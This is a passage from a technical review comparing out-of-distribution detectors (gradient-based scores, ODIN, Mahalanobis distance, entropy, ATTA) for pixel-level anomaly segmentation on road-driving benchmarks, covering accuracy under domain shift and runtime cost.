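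*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) defends gradients more directly. It computes gradients using a label that marks every class as correct, then compares them, layer by layer, with activations and loss values. The gradients separated known from unknown images better than either. But the paper tests activations and loss separately, whereas Igoe and colleagues argue that a combination of features and output can replace the gradient.

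### From the size of the gradient to its direction

More recent detectors mostly use gradients in other ways. *GradOrth* (2023) projects them onto a subspace before taking a norm. It worked best with the ordinary norm, $p = 2$, while GradNorm worked best with $p = 1$ and PGN-uni with 0.3 or 0.5 on most road datasets, so no exponent seems to be best in general. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses gradients to find the features responsible for false confidence and then suppresses those features, so the gradient is used to change the prediction rather than as the score.

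Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, make the fullest case for the gradient's direction. They build on the finding that, in well-trained classifiers, the gradients of known images lie close to a subspace with about one direction per class. GradPCA computes the average gradient for each class from the training images and finds the main directions among these averages. For a new image it subtracts the overall mean gradient to get $\bar g$, and then measures how much of $\bar g$ lies in the subspace:

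$$s = \frac{\|P\bar g\|}{\|\bar g\|}$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace. A low value means OOD. Because $s$ is a ratio, the length of $\bar g$ cancels and only its direction matters. The gradient is that of a number computed from the logits, not of a loss, so the method needs no auxiliary label and avoids the disagreement between PGN-uni and GradNorm.

Seleznova and colleagues argue that because gradients have far more dimensions than features, an unknown image is less likely to fall into the known subspace by chance. Their experiments allow a comparison with kernel PCA, which applies a similar subspace method to the features. The table gives average AUROC. "Pretrained" means the network first learned from a larger general collection of images.

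| Known images and network | GradPCA | Kernel PCA on features | GradOrth | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 94.0% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 82.1% | 78.8% | 66.1% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet, not pretrained | 90.2% | 78.7% | 90.3% | 43.6% |

Gradients did better than features on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-100. The best method on the ImageNet network without pretraining was DICE, which scored 91.7% and relies on sparsity rather than gradients. GradPCA was more consistent across networks than most of its rivals. The results support using the direction of gradients as one good option, but they don't support using their norm, which GradPCA discards. All of these experiments concern whole images.

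### A direct test for pixels

Huang and colleagues tested features and output separately on ImageNet, and doing the same for PGN would answer most of the question. The test would compare $e^{H_{1/2}}$ alone, $\|\psi\|_{1/2}$ alone and their product, which is PGN-uni at $p = 0.5$, on the same segmentation network and test images. If the entropy did as well as the product, the feature norm would be unnecessary. If the product did better than both, the benefit would come from combining uncertainty with feature strength, which doesn't require a gradient.

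Maag and Riedlinger's figures come close to this comparison. On LostAndFound with WideResNet, the ordinary softmax entropy had an AuPRC of 52.0%, the feature norm with $p = 1$ 57.7% and PGN-uni 69.3%, so combining the two seems to help there. But the entropy and feature norm they used are not the exact factors of PGN-uni, and on RoadAnomaly21 the feature norm alone did better than PGN-uni. The same test should also include a true PGN-oh gradient at $p = 0.5$, to show whether the way the gradient combines the two factors has any advantage over simply multiplying them.

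## Does success on whole images carry over to pixels?

Most of the evidence for ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance comes from image classifiers, where ODIN usually beat the maximum softmax probability and the full Mahalanobis method usually beat ODIN. In 2019, Angus and colleagues tested this ranking on pixels and found that it held on only one of their two sets of real images. On later road benchmarks, the best detector also varies by test set.

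### The first comparison on pixels

Angus and colleagues trained two segmentation networks on Cityscapes, PSPNet (67% average IoU) and DeepLabv3+ (79%). They compared seven scores, including maximum softmax probability, entropy, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and the mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout.

They left out the perturbations, so ODIN used only temperature scaling. For the Mahalanobis distance, they also left out the sum over layers. To save memory, they added a layer that cut each feature vector from 512 entries to 32. The layer barely changed PSPNet's accuracy, but it needs training, so their version of the distance isn't strictly post-hoc. The distance needed too much memory to run on DeepLabv3+, which has a much larger feature extractor.

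Another change was to give each class a separate mean for every position in the image, which had worked better in early tests. The score therefore compares a car at the left edge with the training cars that appeared there.

For unknown objects, the researchers used two existing collections. SUN contains 908 kinds of scene, from streets to conference rooms. The researchers matched its labels to Cityscapes classes where they could, ignored ambiguous ones such as "wall", and counted the rest, such as "chair", as OOD. The India Driving Dataset has the same classes as Cityscapes plus the auto-rickshaw. Its buildings and roads look different from the German ones in Cityscapes, and familiar classes tended to get higher entropy scores on it than on Cityscapes, so the researchers counted only auto-rickshaws as unknown and only cars as known. They also tested images of pure noise, and mixed every set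 with Cityscapes images.

They published the results as bar charts, which show the order of the methods but not exact scores. This was the order on PSPNet:

| Test images | Worst of the three | Middle | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
| India Driving Dataset | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | ODIN |

The methods rank in the same order on SUN as on whole images, but the test's design may have helped the Mahalanobis distance. All the unknown pixels came from SUN, while many of the known ones came from Cityscapes, so a method could do well just by detecting images that don't look like Cityscapes. This would help less on the Indian roads, where the known cars look unfamiliar too.

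The position-specific means could also have made the Mahalanobis distance less accurate on the images from India, if the cameras and traffic there meant that cars appeared where few Cityscapes cars had. The cut to 32 dimensions is a less convincing explanation. In the whole-image experiments, the directions that matter little for classification helped mainly to detect unknown images that were very different from the known ones. If the added layer removed mostly those directions, it should have done more harm on SUN than on auto-rickshaws, which resemble cars.

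The results also depended on the network. Mutual information was one of the worst scores on PSPNet, but on DeepLabv3+ it was the best on the Indian roads by three of the study's four measures, followed by ODIN. However, the dropout layers that mutual information needs lowered the average IoU of DeepLabv3+ from 79% to 73%. ODIN did well on both networks, but it was the only method tuned on OOD images.

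Whether the methods rank the same on pixels as on whole images depends on the test. Angus's thesis from August 2019, *Towards Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, used one new dataset and concluded that they do. The November paper used two datasets and two networks and concluded that they do not, although its SUN results alone would have supported Angus's conclusion. The ranking isn't stable for whole images either. Müller and Hein note that in earlier studies of ImageNet classifiers, the plain Mahalanobis distance gave the most varied results.

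### Why scores fall at pixel level

Every method did considerably worse on pixels than on whole images. In the original image-level papers, the measures were mostly around 95% or higher, while Angus and colleagues got much lower values on pixels. Part of this drop may be because the unknowns were harder to detect. Spotting an auto-rickshaw among cars is closer to the image-level tests that took known and unknown images from the same collection, and ODIN also did much worse on those tests.

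The researchers attribute the drop to shadows, partly hidden objects and distant objects, which can disrupt many pixels without changing what the image shows overall. A classifier usually averages its features over the image, so a shadow in one corner has little effect on its score, but a pixel detector can give every pixel in the shadow a high score. In one Cityscapes example, entropy was high at the far end of the road and along the side shaded by a building.

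Borders between classes are a similar problem, and they appear in almost every street scene. The researchers tried to remove them from the score maps with standard image filters that thin or thicken regions, but this improved the results by only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even a small share of such pixels can greatly lower the AuPRC when unknown objects are rare. Fishyscapes LostAndFound has about 350 known pixels for every OOD pixel. Suppose that 1% of the known pixels, all at borders, score higher than every OOD pixel, and that the detector ranks all the other pixels perfectly. Its FPR95 would be an excellent 1%, but its AuPRC would be only about 12%. The imbalance was much smaller in the tests by Angus and colleagues, with about 3 known pixels per OOD pixel on SUN and 7.5 on the Indian roads.

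Confident errors, such as the auto-rickshaw mistaken for a car, cause the opposite problem. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the network's confidence, so it could in principle catch such errors, but on the Indian roads it did even worse than the maximum softmax probability.

### Results on roads like those in Cityscapes

LostAndFound and Fishyscapes LostAndFound share a camera setup with Cityscapes, so they should suit detectors that rely on Cityscapes statistics. The table shows the figures that Maag and Riedlinger compiled for the filtered LostAndFound test set and the Fishyscapes validation set. In the table, PGN refers to PGN-uni with $p = 0.5$.

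| Detector | LostAndFound, AuPRC | LostAndFound, FPR95 | Fishyscapes, AuPRC | Fishyscapes, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGN | 69.3% | 9.8% | 26.9% | 36.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 12.9% | 32.9% | 8.7% |
| ODIN | 52.9% | 30.0% | 15.5% | 38.4% |
| Entropy | 52.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 39.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 30.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% | 40.5% |

The image-level methods do carry over to pixels in the sense that all five AuPRCs are far above the chance levels of about 0.8% and 0.3%. Chan and colleagues conclude that such methods "do not generalize well" to segmentation, based mainly on their own two test sets, which are more varied. In their tests, the gap between these methods and specialized ones was smaller on the two LostAndFound sets.

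ODIN's AuPRC on LostAndFound is almost 23 points higher than that of the maximum softmax probability, but ODIN barely beats plain entropy, which needs neither a temperature nor a perturbation. With the figures from the later version of the benchmark paper (51.0% and 30.7%), ODIN falls slightly behind entropy on LostAndFound. The two scores probably perform similarly because both use the outputs for all the classes, at least when ODIN's temperature is high. If so, most of ODIN's advantage over the maximum softmax probability has little to do with perturbing the image. ODIN's settings on this benchmark are unknown, so better tuning might still widen its lead.

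The Mahalanobis distance beats ODIN by only two points of AuPRC on LostAndFound, but its FPR95 is less than half as high. The FPR95 depends on the unknown pixels that are hardest to detect. For a softmax-based score, these are the pixels that the network confidently mislabels, and detecting them requires a threshold so low that the detector also flags 30% to 40% of the known pixels. The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on confidence in this way. PGN avoids the problem on LostAndFound but not on Fishyscapes, where its FPR95 is close to that of entropy.

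### Why the best detector changes

PGN is clearly best on LostAndFound, and the Mahalanobis distance is best on Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Both datasets use images from the same recordings, but only Fishyscapes includes the background in the evaluation. The background adds many more borders between known classes, where softmax scores tend to be high. It also makes PGN's feature norm less useful, since known background objects seem to have strong features too.

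Chance may also play a part. The Fishyscapes validation set has 100 images with 165 labelled objects, and so few of its pixels are OOD that Chan and colleagues expect results on it to be statistically less reliable than those on RoadAnomaly21. The six-point difference in AuPRC between the two best detectors is weaker evidence than the 28-point difference in FPR95.

The methods look worse when scored by the objects they find. The table shows results from Chan and colleagues, who count an object as found if its overlap with the flagged regions exceeds 0.5. The last column shows the false regions when the benchmark keeps small ones.

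| Test set and detector | Objects missed | False regions | False regions, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, ODIN | 971 of 1,709 | 1,303 | 5,962 |
| LostAndFound, Mahalanobis | 1,126 of 1,709 | 2,314 | 7,677 |
| LostAndFound, maximum softmax | 1,575 of 1,709 | 602 | 31,481 |
| Fishyscapes, ODIN | 146 of 165 | 142 | 6,113 |
| Fishyscapes, Mahalanobis | 132 of 165 | 147 | 4,009 |
| Fishyscapes, maximum softmax | 164 of 165 | 199 | 23,134 |

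Even the Mahalanobis distance misses 80% of the objects on Fishyscapes, and without the size filter it produces about 40 false regions per image. On LostAndFound, ODIN finds more objects and produces fewer false regions than the Mahalanobis distance, although its AuPRC is slightly lower.

Maag and Riedlinger report a component-level F1 of 45.4% for PGN on LostAndFound, compared with 42.4% for entropy, 34.5% for ODIN and 22.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. PGN's lead over entropy is much smaller for objects than for pixels. The figures for ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance match those in the first version of the benchmark paper, which had a stricter rule for false regions. The later version gives 38.1% and 24.6%, so the order stays the same. On Fishyscapes, the Mahalanobis distance leads with 19.2%, followed by PGN with 16.5% and ODIN with 9.7%.

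### Do the entries share a network?

Differences between the networks do not seem to explain the detectors' ranking on these two test sets. Chan and colleagues used DeepLabv3+ with a WideResNet38 backbone for the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance. Maag and Riedlinger computed entropy with the same type of network, and PGN's results match the WideResNet38 rows of their ablation. The two groups report an average IoU of 90.3% and 90.58% on the Cityscapes validation images, so they probably used the same or nearly the same weights.

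PGN's RoadAnomaly21 entry of 42.8% matches its result with the SEResNeXt50 network, whereas the ODIN and Mahalanobis entries use WideResNet38. With WideResNet38, PGN scored 36.7% on RoadAnomaly21.

The choice of network can matter a lot. In the ablation with exponent $p = 0.3$, switching from WideResNet38 to SEResNeXt50 raised PGN-uni's AuPRC by about ten points on LostAndFound but lowered it by about four on Fishyscapes. The exponent matters too. With WideResNet38 and $p = 0.1$, PGN-uni scored below both ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on LostAndFound. On Fishyscapes, no combination of network, label and exponent in the ablation reached the Mahalanobis distance's AuPRC of 32.9%.

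### A rerun with the same backbone

Separate experiments show how much the implementation matters. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests several standard scores, including the Mahalanobis distance but not ODIN or PGN, on DeepLabv3+ with WideResNet38. It reports average precision, a way of calculating the area under the precision-recall curve.

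| Detector | LostAndFound, AuPRC | LostAndFound, FPR95 | Fishyscapes, AuPRC | Fishyscapes, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.6% | 24.5% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| Entropy | 50.7% | 17.0% | 10.4% | 40.3% |
| Maximum softmax | 38.2% | 18.6% | 4.6% | 40.6% |

The best of these three also depends on the test set, with entropy leading on LostAndFound and the Mahalanobis distance far ahead on Fishyscapes. Tian and colleagues point out that LostAndFound tests only the fairly uniform road surface, while Fishyscapes includes many different kinds of known pixels.

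The LostAndFound figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this test used all 1,203 images in the official test set, including those with children and bicycles as obstacles, instead of the filtered version.

The Fishyscapes figures come from the same 100 validation images as before. Entropy and the maximum softmax probability changed by less than four points, but the AuPRC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 32.9% to 56.6%. Once the network is fixed, the softmax scores can vary little, but the distance still depends on how the researchers estimate the means and covariances, including which pixels they use and whether the classes share a covariance matrix. Both versions of the distance beat PGN's 26.9% on this set, but they differ from each other by 24 points, while the benchmark's version beats PGN by only six.

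The rerun also suggests that entropy is too weak a baseline for judging PGN. Energy, which also reflects the overall level of the logits, reached an AuPRC of 66.4% on the unfiltered LostAndFound set, compared with 50.7% for entropy. Energy's score is close to PGN's 69.3% on the filtered set. On Fishyscapes, energy reached only 16.1%, well below PGN, so it has the same problem with the background as the softmax scores.

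## What happens when the road, the weather or the country changes?

The two LostAndFound sets closely resemble Cityscapes. RoadObstacle21 adds other road surfaces, and RoadAnomaly21 adds other cameras and countries. The two best detectors on the LostAndFound sets each perform poorly on one of these datasets, PGN on RoadObstacle21 and the Mahalanobis distance on RoadAnomaly21.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish domain shift from semantic shift in terms of an input $X$ and its label $Y$. For a classifier of dogs and cats, a dog in a raincoat is a domain shift, which changes $P(X)$ but not $P(Y|X)$, and a fox is a semantic shift, which changes $P(Y|X)$. The Mahalanobis distance reflects only $P(X)$, so it can give the dog in the raincoat a higher score than the fox.

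### How each detector reacts to an unfamiliar road

Suppose that a new road surface displaces every road feature vector by the same vector $\delta$, and that the features otherwise keep their Gaussian spread. With $D$ features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance then rises from $D$ to

$$D + \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

If a new road shifts each of 256 uncorrelated features by half a standard deviation, the mean squared Mahalanobis distance of its pixels rises by 64. Each shift is small, but the total is large compared with the standard deviation of squared distances on the familiar road, which is about 23. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar road pixels would flag more than 80% of the new ones.

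An obstacle on the new road may still stand out from its surroundings. If its features undergo the same shift as the road's, and that shift is unrelated to what distinguishes the obstacle from road, its distance also rises by about 64. The ranking of pixels within the image then stays the same, but the old threshold no longer works.

ODIN's OOD score rises only if the change makes the network less confident. If wet asphalt reflects a building, the logit for "road" might fall from 10 to 6 while the logit for "building" rises from 1 to 5. The top logit's average lead over the others shrinks, so the score rises. A change that doesn't alter the logits doesn't affect the score, however unusual the features are. This avoids false alarms on a snowy road that is safe to drive on, but it also means ODIN can miss a flooded one.

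PGN multiplies an entropy term by the feature norm, and a domain shift can push these in opposite directions. Haze, for example, might halve all the features of a pixel, which also halves the logits if we ignore any constants that the last layer adds. If the original logits were 4, 0 and 0, the entropy term at $p = 0.5$ would rise from 1.56 to 2.37, but the feature norm would halve, so the score would fall by about 24%. Gravel or cracks might instead activate more features and make the network less certain. Both factors would then rise, and plain road would start to score like an obstacle.

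### Results on the two varied benchmarks

Maag and Riedlinger list these results, in which PGN again means PGN-uni with $p = 0.5$:

| Detector | RoadObstacle21, AuPRC | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21, AuPRC | RoadAnomaly21, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 22.1% | 15.3% | 33.1% | 71.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.9% | 13.1% | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Entropy | 20.6% | 16.3% | 31.6% | 71.9% |
| PGN | 16.5% | 19.7% | 42.8% | 56.4% |
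| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 72.1% |
| Random score | about 0.3% | 95% | about 14% | 95% |

On RoadAnomaly21, the Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance. PGN is clearly ahead, and would still lead if it used the same network as the other detectors. On RoadObstacle21, PGN has the highest FPR95 of the five detectors. Maag and Riedlinger describe it there as "not clearly superior" to entropy, but entropy did better on all five measures in their table.

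Both older methods detect objects poorly. At an overlap cutoff of 0.25, the most lenient that Chan and colleagues report, ODIN missed 260 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and produced 1,072 false regions in 327 images. The Mahalanobis distance missed 293 and produced 1,101 false regions. (Under the stricter rule in their preprint, the false regions number 1,220 and 1,265.) Both methods averaged more than three false regions per image, even after the benchmark had removed the small ones. On RoadAnomaly21, which has only 100 images, ODIN missed 181 of 262 objects and produced 924 false regions, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 206 and produced 1,433.

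PGN's component-level F1 on RoadObstacle21 was 7.4%, between ODIN's 9.4% and the Mahalanobis distance's 4.7%. On RoadAnomaly21, PGN had the highest score of the three at 9.7%, compared with 5.2% for ODIN and 2.7% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Do the results include night and snow?

The sources conflict on whether the 327 images of RoadObstacle21 include night scenes and snowy surroundings. Shoeb and colleagues say they do, and a summary table by Chan and colleagues also lists both. But Chan and colleagues say that they excluded the 85 extra images of night and extreme weather from their numerical experiments because of the large domain shift.

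The 30 night images are in addition to the 327 images. In their preprint, Chan and colleagues sort the images by type of scene, and the seven groups other than night contain 40, 47, 33, 66, 30, 72 and 39 images, which add up to 327. The 327 images do include snow, but it lies beside a cracked road.

The main results therefore leave out night scenes and snowstorms. PGN's scores probably leave them out too. Maag and Riedlinger count the extra images as part of the test set, but their scores come from the official benchmark, and Shoeb and colleagues list the same scores under the 327-image set.

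The void regions on RoadAnomaly21 also hide some of the effect of domain shift, because they include places where a strong shift makes the class unclear.

RoadObstacle21 doesn't test much of a change of country, because Chan and colleagues took all its images in Germany and Switzerland. RoadAnomaly21 has images from around the world, but the camera changes along with the country. It extends an older collection, RoadAnomaly, which Shoeb and colleagues left out of their survey because its camera height and viewpoint can be unrealistic for driving.

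### Is domain shift to blame?

Chan and colleagues attribute the weak results of the Mahalanobis distance to domain shift, particularly on the varied surfaces of RoadObstacle21, because the method relies on Cityscapes statistics. Its AuPRC was 34 points lower on RoadObstacle21 than on LostAndFound. But obstacles are also rarer in RoadObstacle21, with one obstacle pixel for every 326 road pixels instead of one for every 128, which lowers precision even if the detector works just as well.

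We can work out how much. Suppose that at every threshold the detector flags the same share of obstacle pixels and the same share of road pixels on both datasets. Since there are 2.55 times as many road pixels per obstacle pixel, a precision of $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + 2.55\,(1-p)}$$

AuPRC is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Because $p'$ is a convex function of $p$, the average of $p'$ is at least the value the formula gives for the average of $p$. Putting the LostAndFound AuPRC into the formula therefore gives the lowest AuPRC that rarity alone could cause.

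| Detector | Lowest AuPRC from rarity alone | Actual AuPRC on RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | about 14% | 15.7% |
| ODIN | about 31% | 22.1% |
| Entropy | about 30% | 20.6% |
| Mahalanobis | about 32% | 20.9% |
| PGN | about 47% | 16.5% |

Rarity could explain up to two thirds of the drop for the Mahalanobis distance and the whole drop for the maximum softmax probability. The remaining drop is only slightly larger for the Mahalanobis distance than for ODIN and entropy, which don't use Cityscapes feature statistics.

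FPR95 does not depend on how rare the obstacles are, and it supports the explanation even less. A harder road surface should have raised FPR95, but ODIN's halved, from 30.0% to 15.3%. For the Mahalanobis distance it hardly changed, from 12.9% to 13.1%, the lowest of the five detectors on RoadObstacle21.

The obstacles probably made the difference. RoadObstacle21 has 31 types, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, while the filtered LostAndFound set has seven. The network may confidently mistake fewer of the RoadObstacle21 obstacles for road, which would lower the FPR95 of softmax-based scores. Size is an unlikely reason, since the obstacles in both sets fall in the same size range.

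ODIN's AuPRC fell further than rarity can explain, even though its FPR95 improved. A few high-scoring road pixels at reflections or cracks can have this effect, just as border pixels can, because they sharply reduce precision but barely affect FPR95. Domain shift may therefore well have caused part of the drop in AuPRC for ODIN as well as for the Mahalanobis distance.

The explanation fits another method in the benchmark much better. Learned embedding density also compares features with the training data, but it learns a flexible density instead of fitting one Gaussian per class. It beat the Mahalanobis distance on LostAndFound, with an AuPRC of 61.7%, but on RoadObstacle21 its AuPRC fell to 0.8% and its FPR95 rose from 10.4% to 46.4%. The simpler Gaussian model performed far better on the new roads, although the two methods used different networks.

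PGN is the only one of the three detectors whose FPR95 clearly worsened, from 9.8% to 19.7%. The feature norm may be responsible, if the new surfaces activate the features more strongly than plain road does. With WideResNet38, if the only change had been that obstacle pixels were rarer, the norm alone ($p = 1$) would have had an AuPRC of at least 35% on RoadObstacle21, but it had 8.0%. But with SEResNeXt50, the norm alone did better on RoadObstacle21 than PGN did at $p = 0.5$, so the entropy term must also contribute to the problem.

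The evidence against the Mahalanobis distance is stronger on RoadAnomaly21, where its FPR95 is 87.0%. But the kind of object matters there too. In the preprint, its FPR95 was about 87% on images with only animals or only vehicles, and 65% on those with other objects, such as cones and tents, though that last group has only 12 images. The benchmark changes the objects, the camera and the surroundings at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

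### One type of road at a time

The breakdown by scene in the preprint comes closer to isolating the effect of the road. It gives these AuPRCs:

| Scene | Images | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey asphalt, village and forest | 66 | 43.4% | 76.2% | 84.7% |
| Brick road | 39 | 32.7% | 51.1% | 83.6% |
| Gravel road | 33 | 39.5% | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 61.2% |
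| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 69.3% | 75.7% | 46.7% |
| Cracked road beside snow | 40 | 11.7% | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| Night (not in the main results) | 30 | 6.0% | 8.8% | 14.2% |

The obstacles and their sizes also differ between scenes, so the surface may not be the cause of a low figure in one row. Comparing the detectors within a row is safer. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on five of the seven surfaces. It also beat ODIN at night, and in snowstorms it scored 21.2% against ODIN's 6.7%. An unfamiliar surface is not always a problem for it, since it did almost as well on brick as on grey asphalt. Reflections and cracks seem to be much bigger problems.

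The overall result is puzzling because the Mahalanobis distance loses its advantage over ODIN when the benchmark pools all the pixels. Averaged over the seven surfaces and weighted by the number of images, its AuPRC is about 52% and ODIN's is about 43%. With the pixels pooled, the figures fall to 21% and 22%.

Pooled and averaged AuPRCs can differ, partly because some images contain far more obstacle pixels than others. But a likely reason for such a large gap is that scores are not comparable between surfaces. If sunlit wet road has greater distances than a stuffed toy on grey asphalt, pooling ranks the wet road above the toy, even though the toy stands out clearly in its own image. The displacement $\delta$ would have this effect, and would also explain why the Mahalanobis distance loses more from pooling than ODIN does.

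Domain shift would then harm the Mahalanobis distance mainly by raising or lowering all the scores in a scene, and less by changing how its pixels rank against each other. A single threshold for all roads can't correct for this. Comparing each pixel's score with the typical road score in the same image might recover some of the lost performance, as long as most of the pixels the network labels as road are road.

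### Changing only the weather

*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) isolates the effect of weather by adding artificial smog to street images and comparing the scores before and after. In the smog, the detector tends to give high scores to known classes, and its accuracy drops markedly. The objects and the camera are the same in both versions, so neither rarity nor a different choice of obstacles can explain the drop.

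The detector in this comparison was PEBAL, which Tian and colleagues trained with outside objects. Its score comes from the energy of the logits, so the result is more relevant to ODIN and PGN than to the Mahalanobis distance. It is only indirect evidence for all three. Gao and colleagues' later experiments on unfamiliar domains also used trained detectors. The nearest controlled test of ODIN is the one on whole images, where it flagged line drawings of familiar classes far more often than photographs of new ones. Running all three detectors on the same clear and smoggy street images would be a simple way to get direct evidence.

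### Adapting to the scene without absorbing the object

One remedy is to adapt the network to current driving conditions. Many segmentation networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of activations and divide by a standard deviation, both normally computed from the training data. If a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and smog changes these to 6 and 1, the layer's output will be centred on −2 instead of 0. Recomputing the mean and standard deviation from the test image restores the output to the scale on which the later layers were trained.

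This could restore some of the lost confidence for ODIN and PGN, and it could bring the features closer to the stored class means for the Mahalanobis distance. But Gao and colleagues found that it can make detection worse on familiar scenes, because a single image or a small batch gives unreliable statistics.

It can also hide the unknown object. Suppose that in one channel, known pixels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the object's activation is 10. With the stored statistics, the object is 10 standard deviations from the mean. If it fills 40% of the image, as the largest objects in RoadAnomaly21 do, the new mean is 4 and the new standard deviation is 5. The object's normalized activation drops to 1.2, while the known pixels average about −0.8. An obstacle with the same activation that covers 0.12% of the image would still have a normalized activation of 9.4.

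ATTA (anomaly-aware test-time adaptation) therefore updates the statistics only as far as the image seems to need it. For each normalization layer $l$, it measures how far the image's mean and standard deviation are from the training values, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two corresponding Gaussians. It adds up these divergences and converts the sum into a probability $P$ that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain:

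$$P = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{a + \sum_l \mathrm{KL}_l}{b}\Big)$$

The training data determine $a$ and $b$. The layer then uses the mean

$$\hat\mu_l = P\,\mu_l(x) + (1-P)\,\mu_l^{\mathrm{train}}$$

and mixes the variances in the same way. In the smog example, with $P = 0.8$, the mean would be 6.8. The statistics cover the whole image, however, so a very large unknown object could raise $P$ by itself and trigger the update that hides it.

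A second common remedy is to adjust the network's weights so that its predictions on the test image have lower entropy. This makes the network more confident about smoggy road, which reduces false alarms, but it also makes the network more confident about the unknown object, which lowers the object's OOD score. Gao and colleagues give this as a main reason ordinary test-time adaptation fails for this task.

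ATTA tries to avoid this by adding an "unknown" class. It fits two Gaussians to the OOD scores in the image, treats the one with the higher mean as the unknown pixels, and converts each pixel's score into a probability that the pixel is unknown. It then selects the pixels where this probability is clearly high or low and trains the network to be more certain that they are unknown or known. The unknown class gets extra weight because it usually has few pixels. After each image or batch, the network returns to its original weights so that mistakes do not build up.

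ATTA's weak point is its assumption that the scores form two groups. An ordinary street has no unknown objects, but ATTA will still fit two Gaussians to its scores, and the higher one may only capture the borders between classes. If ATTA's confidence on those pixels is high, it will reinforce the false alarms.

Shoeb and colleagues list an AuPRC of 76.3% and an FPR95 of 2.8% for ATTA on RoadObstacle21, compared with 5.0% and 12.7% for PEBAL. Their table doesn't show which detector ATTA was added to, so we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptation. ATTA also needs an OOD score that is differentiable with respect to the weights, and a detector that uses ATTA is no longer post-hoc because ATTA changes those weights.

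The Mahalanobis distance allows a simpler repair that leaves the network alone, which is to recompute the class means and covariances from the new scenes. Since there are no true labels, the predicted ones have to serve, and an obstacle that the network labels as road then counts as road. Suppose that such an obstacle makes up a share $s$ of the pixels labelled road, and that it lies $a$ standard deviations from the true road mean in some direction. After refitting, the mean has moved towards the obstacle and the variance in that direction has grown, so the direction contributes

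$$\frac{(1-s)^2a^2}{1+s(1-s)a^2} < \frac{1-s}{s}$$

to the obstacle's squared distance. The limit on the right holds however large $a$ is. If the obstacle makes up 30% of the pixels, the contribution stays below 2.4, which is invisible next to the ordinary variation of 256 features. At 0.3%, the limit is about 332, and an obstacle 20 standard deviations away would still contribute about 181 of its original 400.

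Refitting over many images is therefore much safer than refitting over one, because a single obstacle makes up a tiny share of the data. But the statistics also take longer to adapt when the car enters a tunnel or a snowstorm.

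## What do the three detectors cost to run?

A detector in a car or train has to keep up with the camera. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, aim for 25 frames per second, which leaves 40 milliseconds per frame for the network and the detector together. Published measurements for the three detectors range from about 1% more time than the network alone, for PGN, to about 50 times as long, for the Mahalanobis distance. Much of that difference seems to come from how the detectors were coded rather than from the methods themselves. *Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) concludes that existing detectors were either accurate or fast, but not both, and this may also partly reflect the code.

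### ODIN's three passes

ODIN runs the network forward, then backward to the image, then forward again on the changed image. In a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose of that matrix, so it takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass. Training also requires a gradient for every weight, which takes about as many multiplications again, but ODIN doesn't need these. ODIN should therefore do about three times as much arithmetic as the plain network, or four times if the software computes the weight gradients anyway.

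Memory can be the tighter limit. In normal use, the software discards a layer's activations once later layers have used them, but a backward pass needs most of them. A map of 256 features at 256 × 512 locations takes 128 MiB in 32-bit numbers. If a network produces 40 such maps, ODIN has to hold 5 GiB for its backward pass, while the plain network needs only a few maps at a time. Storing only some of the maps and recomputing the others saves memory but requires up to one more forward pass.

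Temperature scaling alone needs none of this. With 19 classes and about two million pixels, it takes about 40 million divisions per image. The light segmentation network that Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) timed in *DenseHybrid* uses about 202 billion operations on an image of that size, so the divisions would add 0.02%. They can be avoided by dividing the last layer's weights and constants by the temperature once, in advance, which gives the same result because logits are weighted sums.

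The perturbation thus accounts for nearly all of ODIN's extra computation, and it may improve detection only slightly. In *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2018) found full ODIN only modestly better than the maximum softmax probability on pixels and left it out of their tables.

### Measured times for ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance

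Three groups have timed ODIN on segmentation networks, and two of them also timed the Mahalanobis distance. The first column of the table comes from Chan and colleagues, who used a Quadro P6000, an older workstation GPU. The second comes from *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020). The third, measured on a newer RTX 3090, comes from *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation* (Gummadi, Kent and colleagues, 2023).

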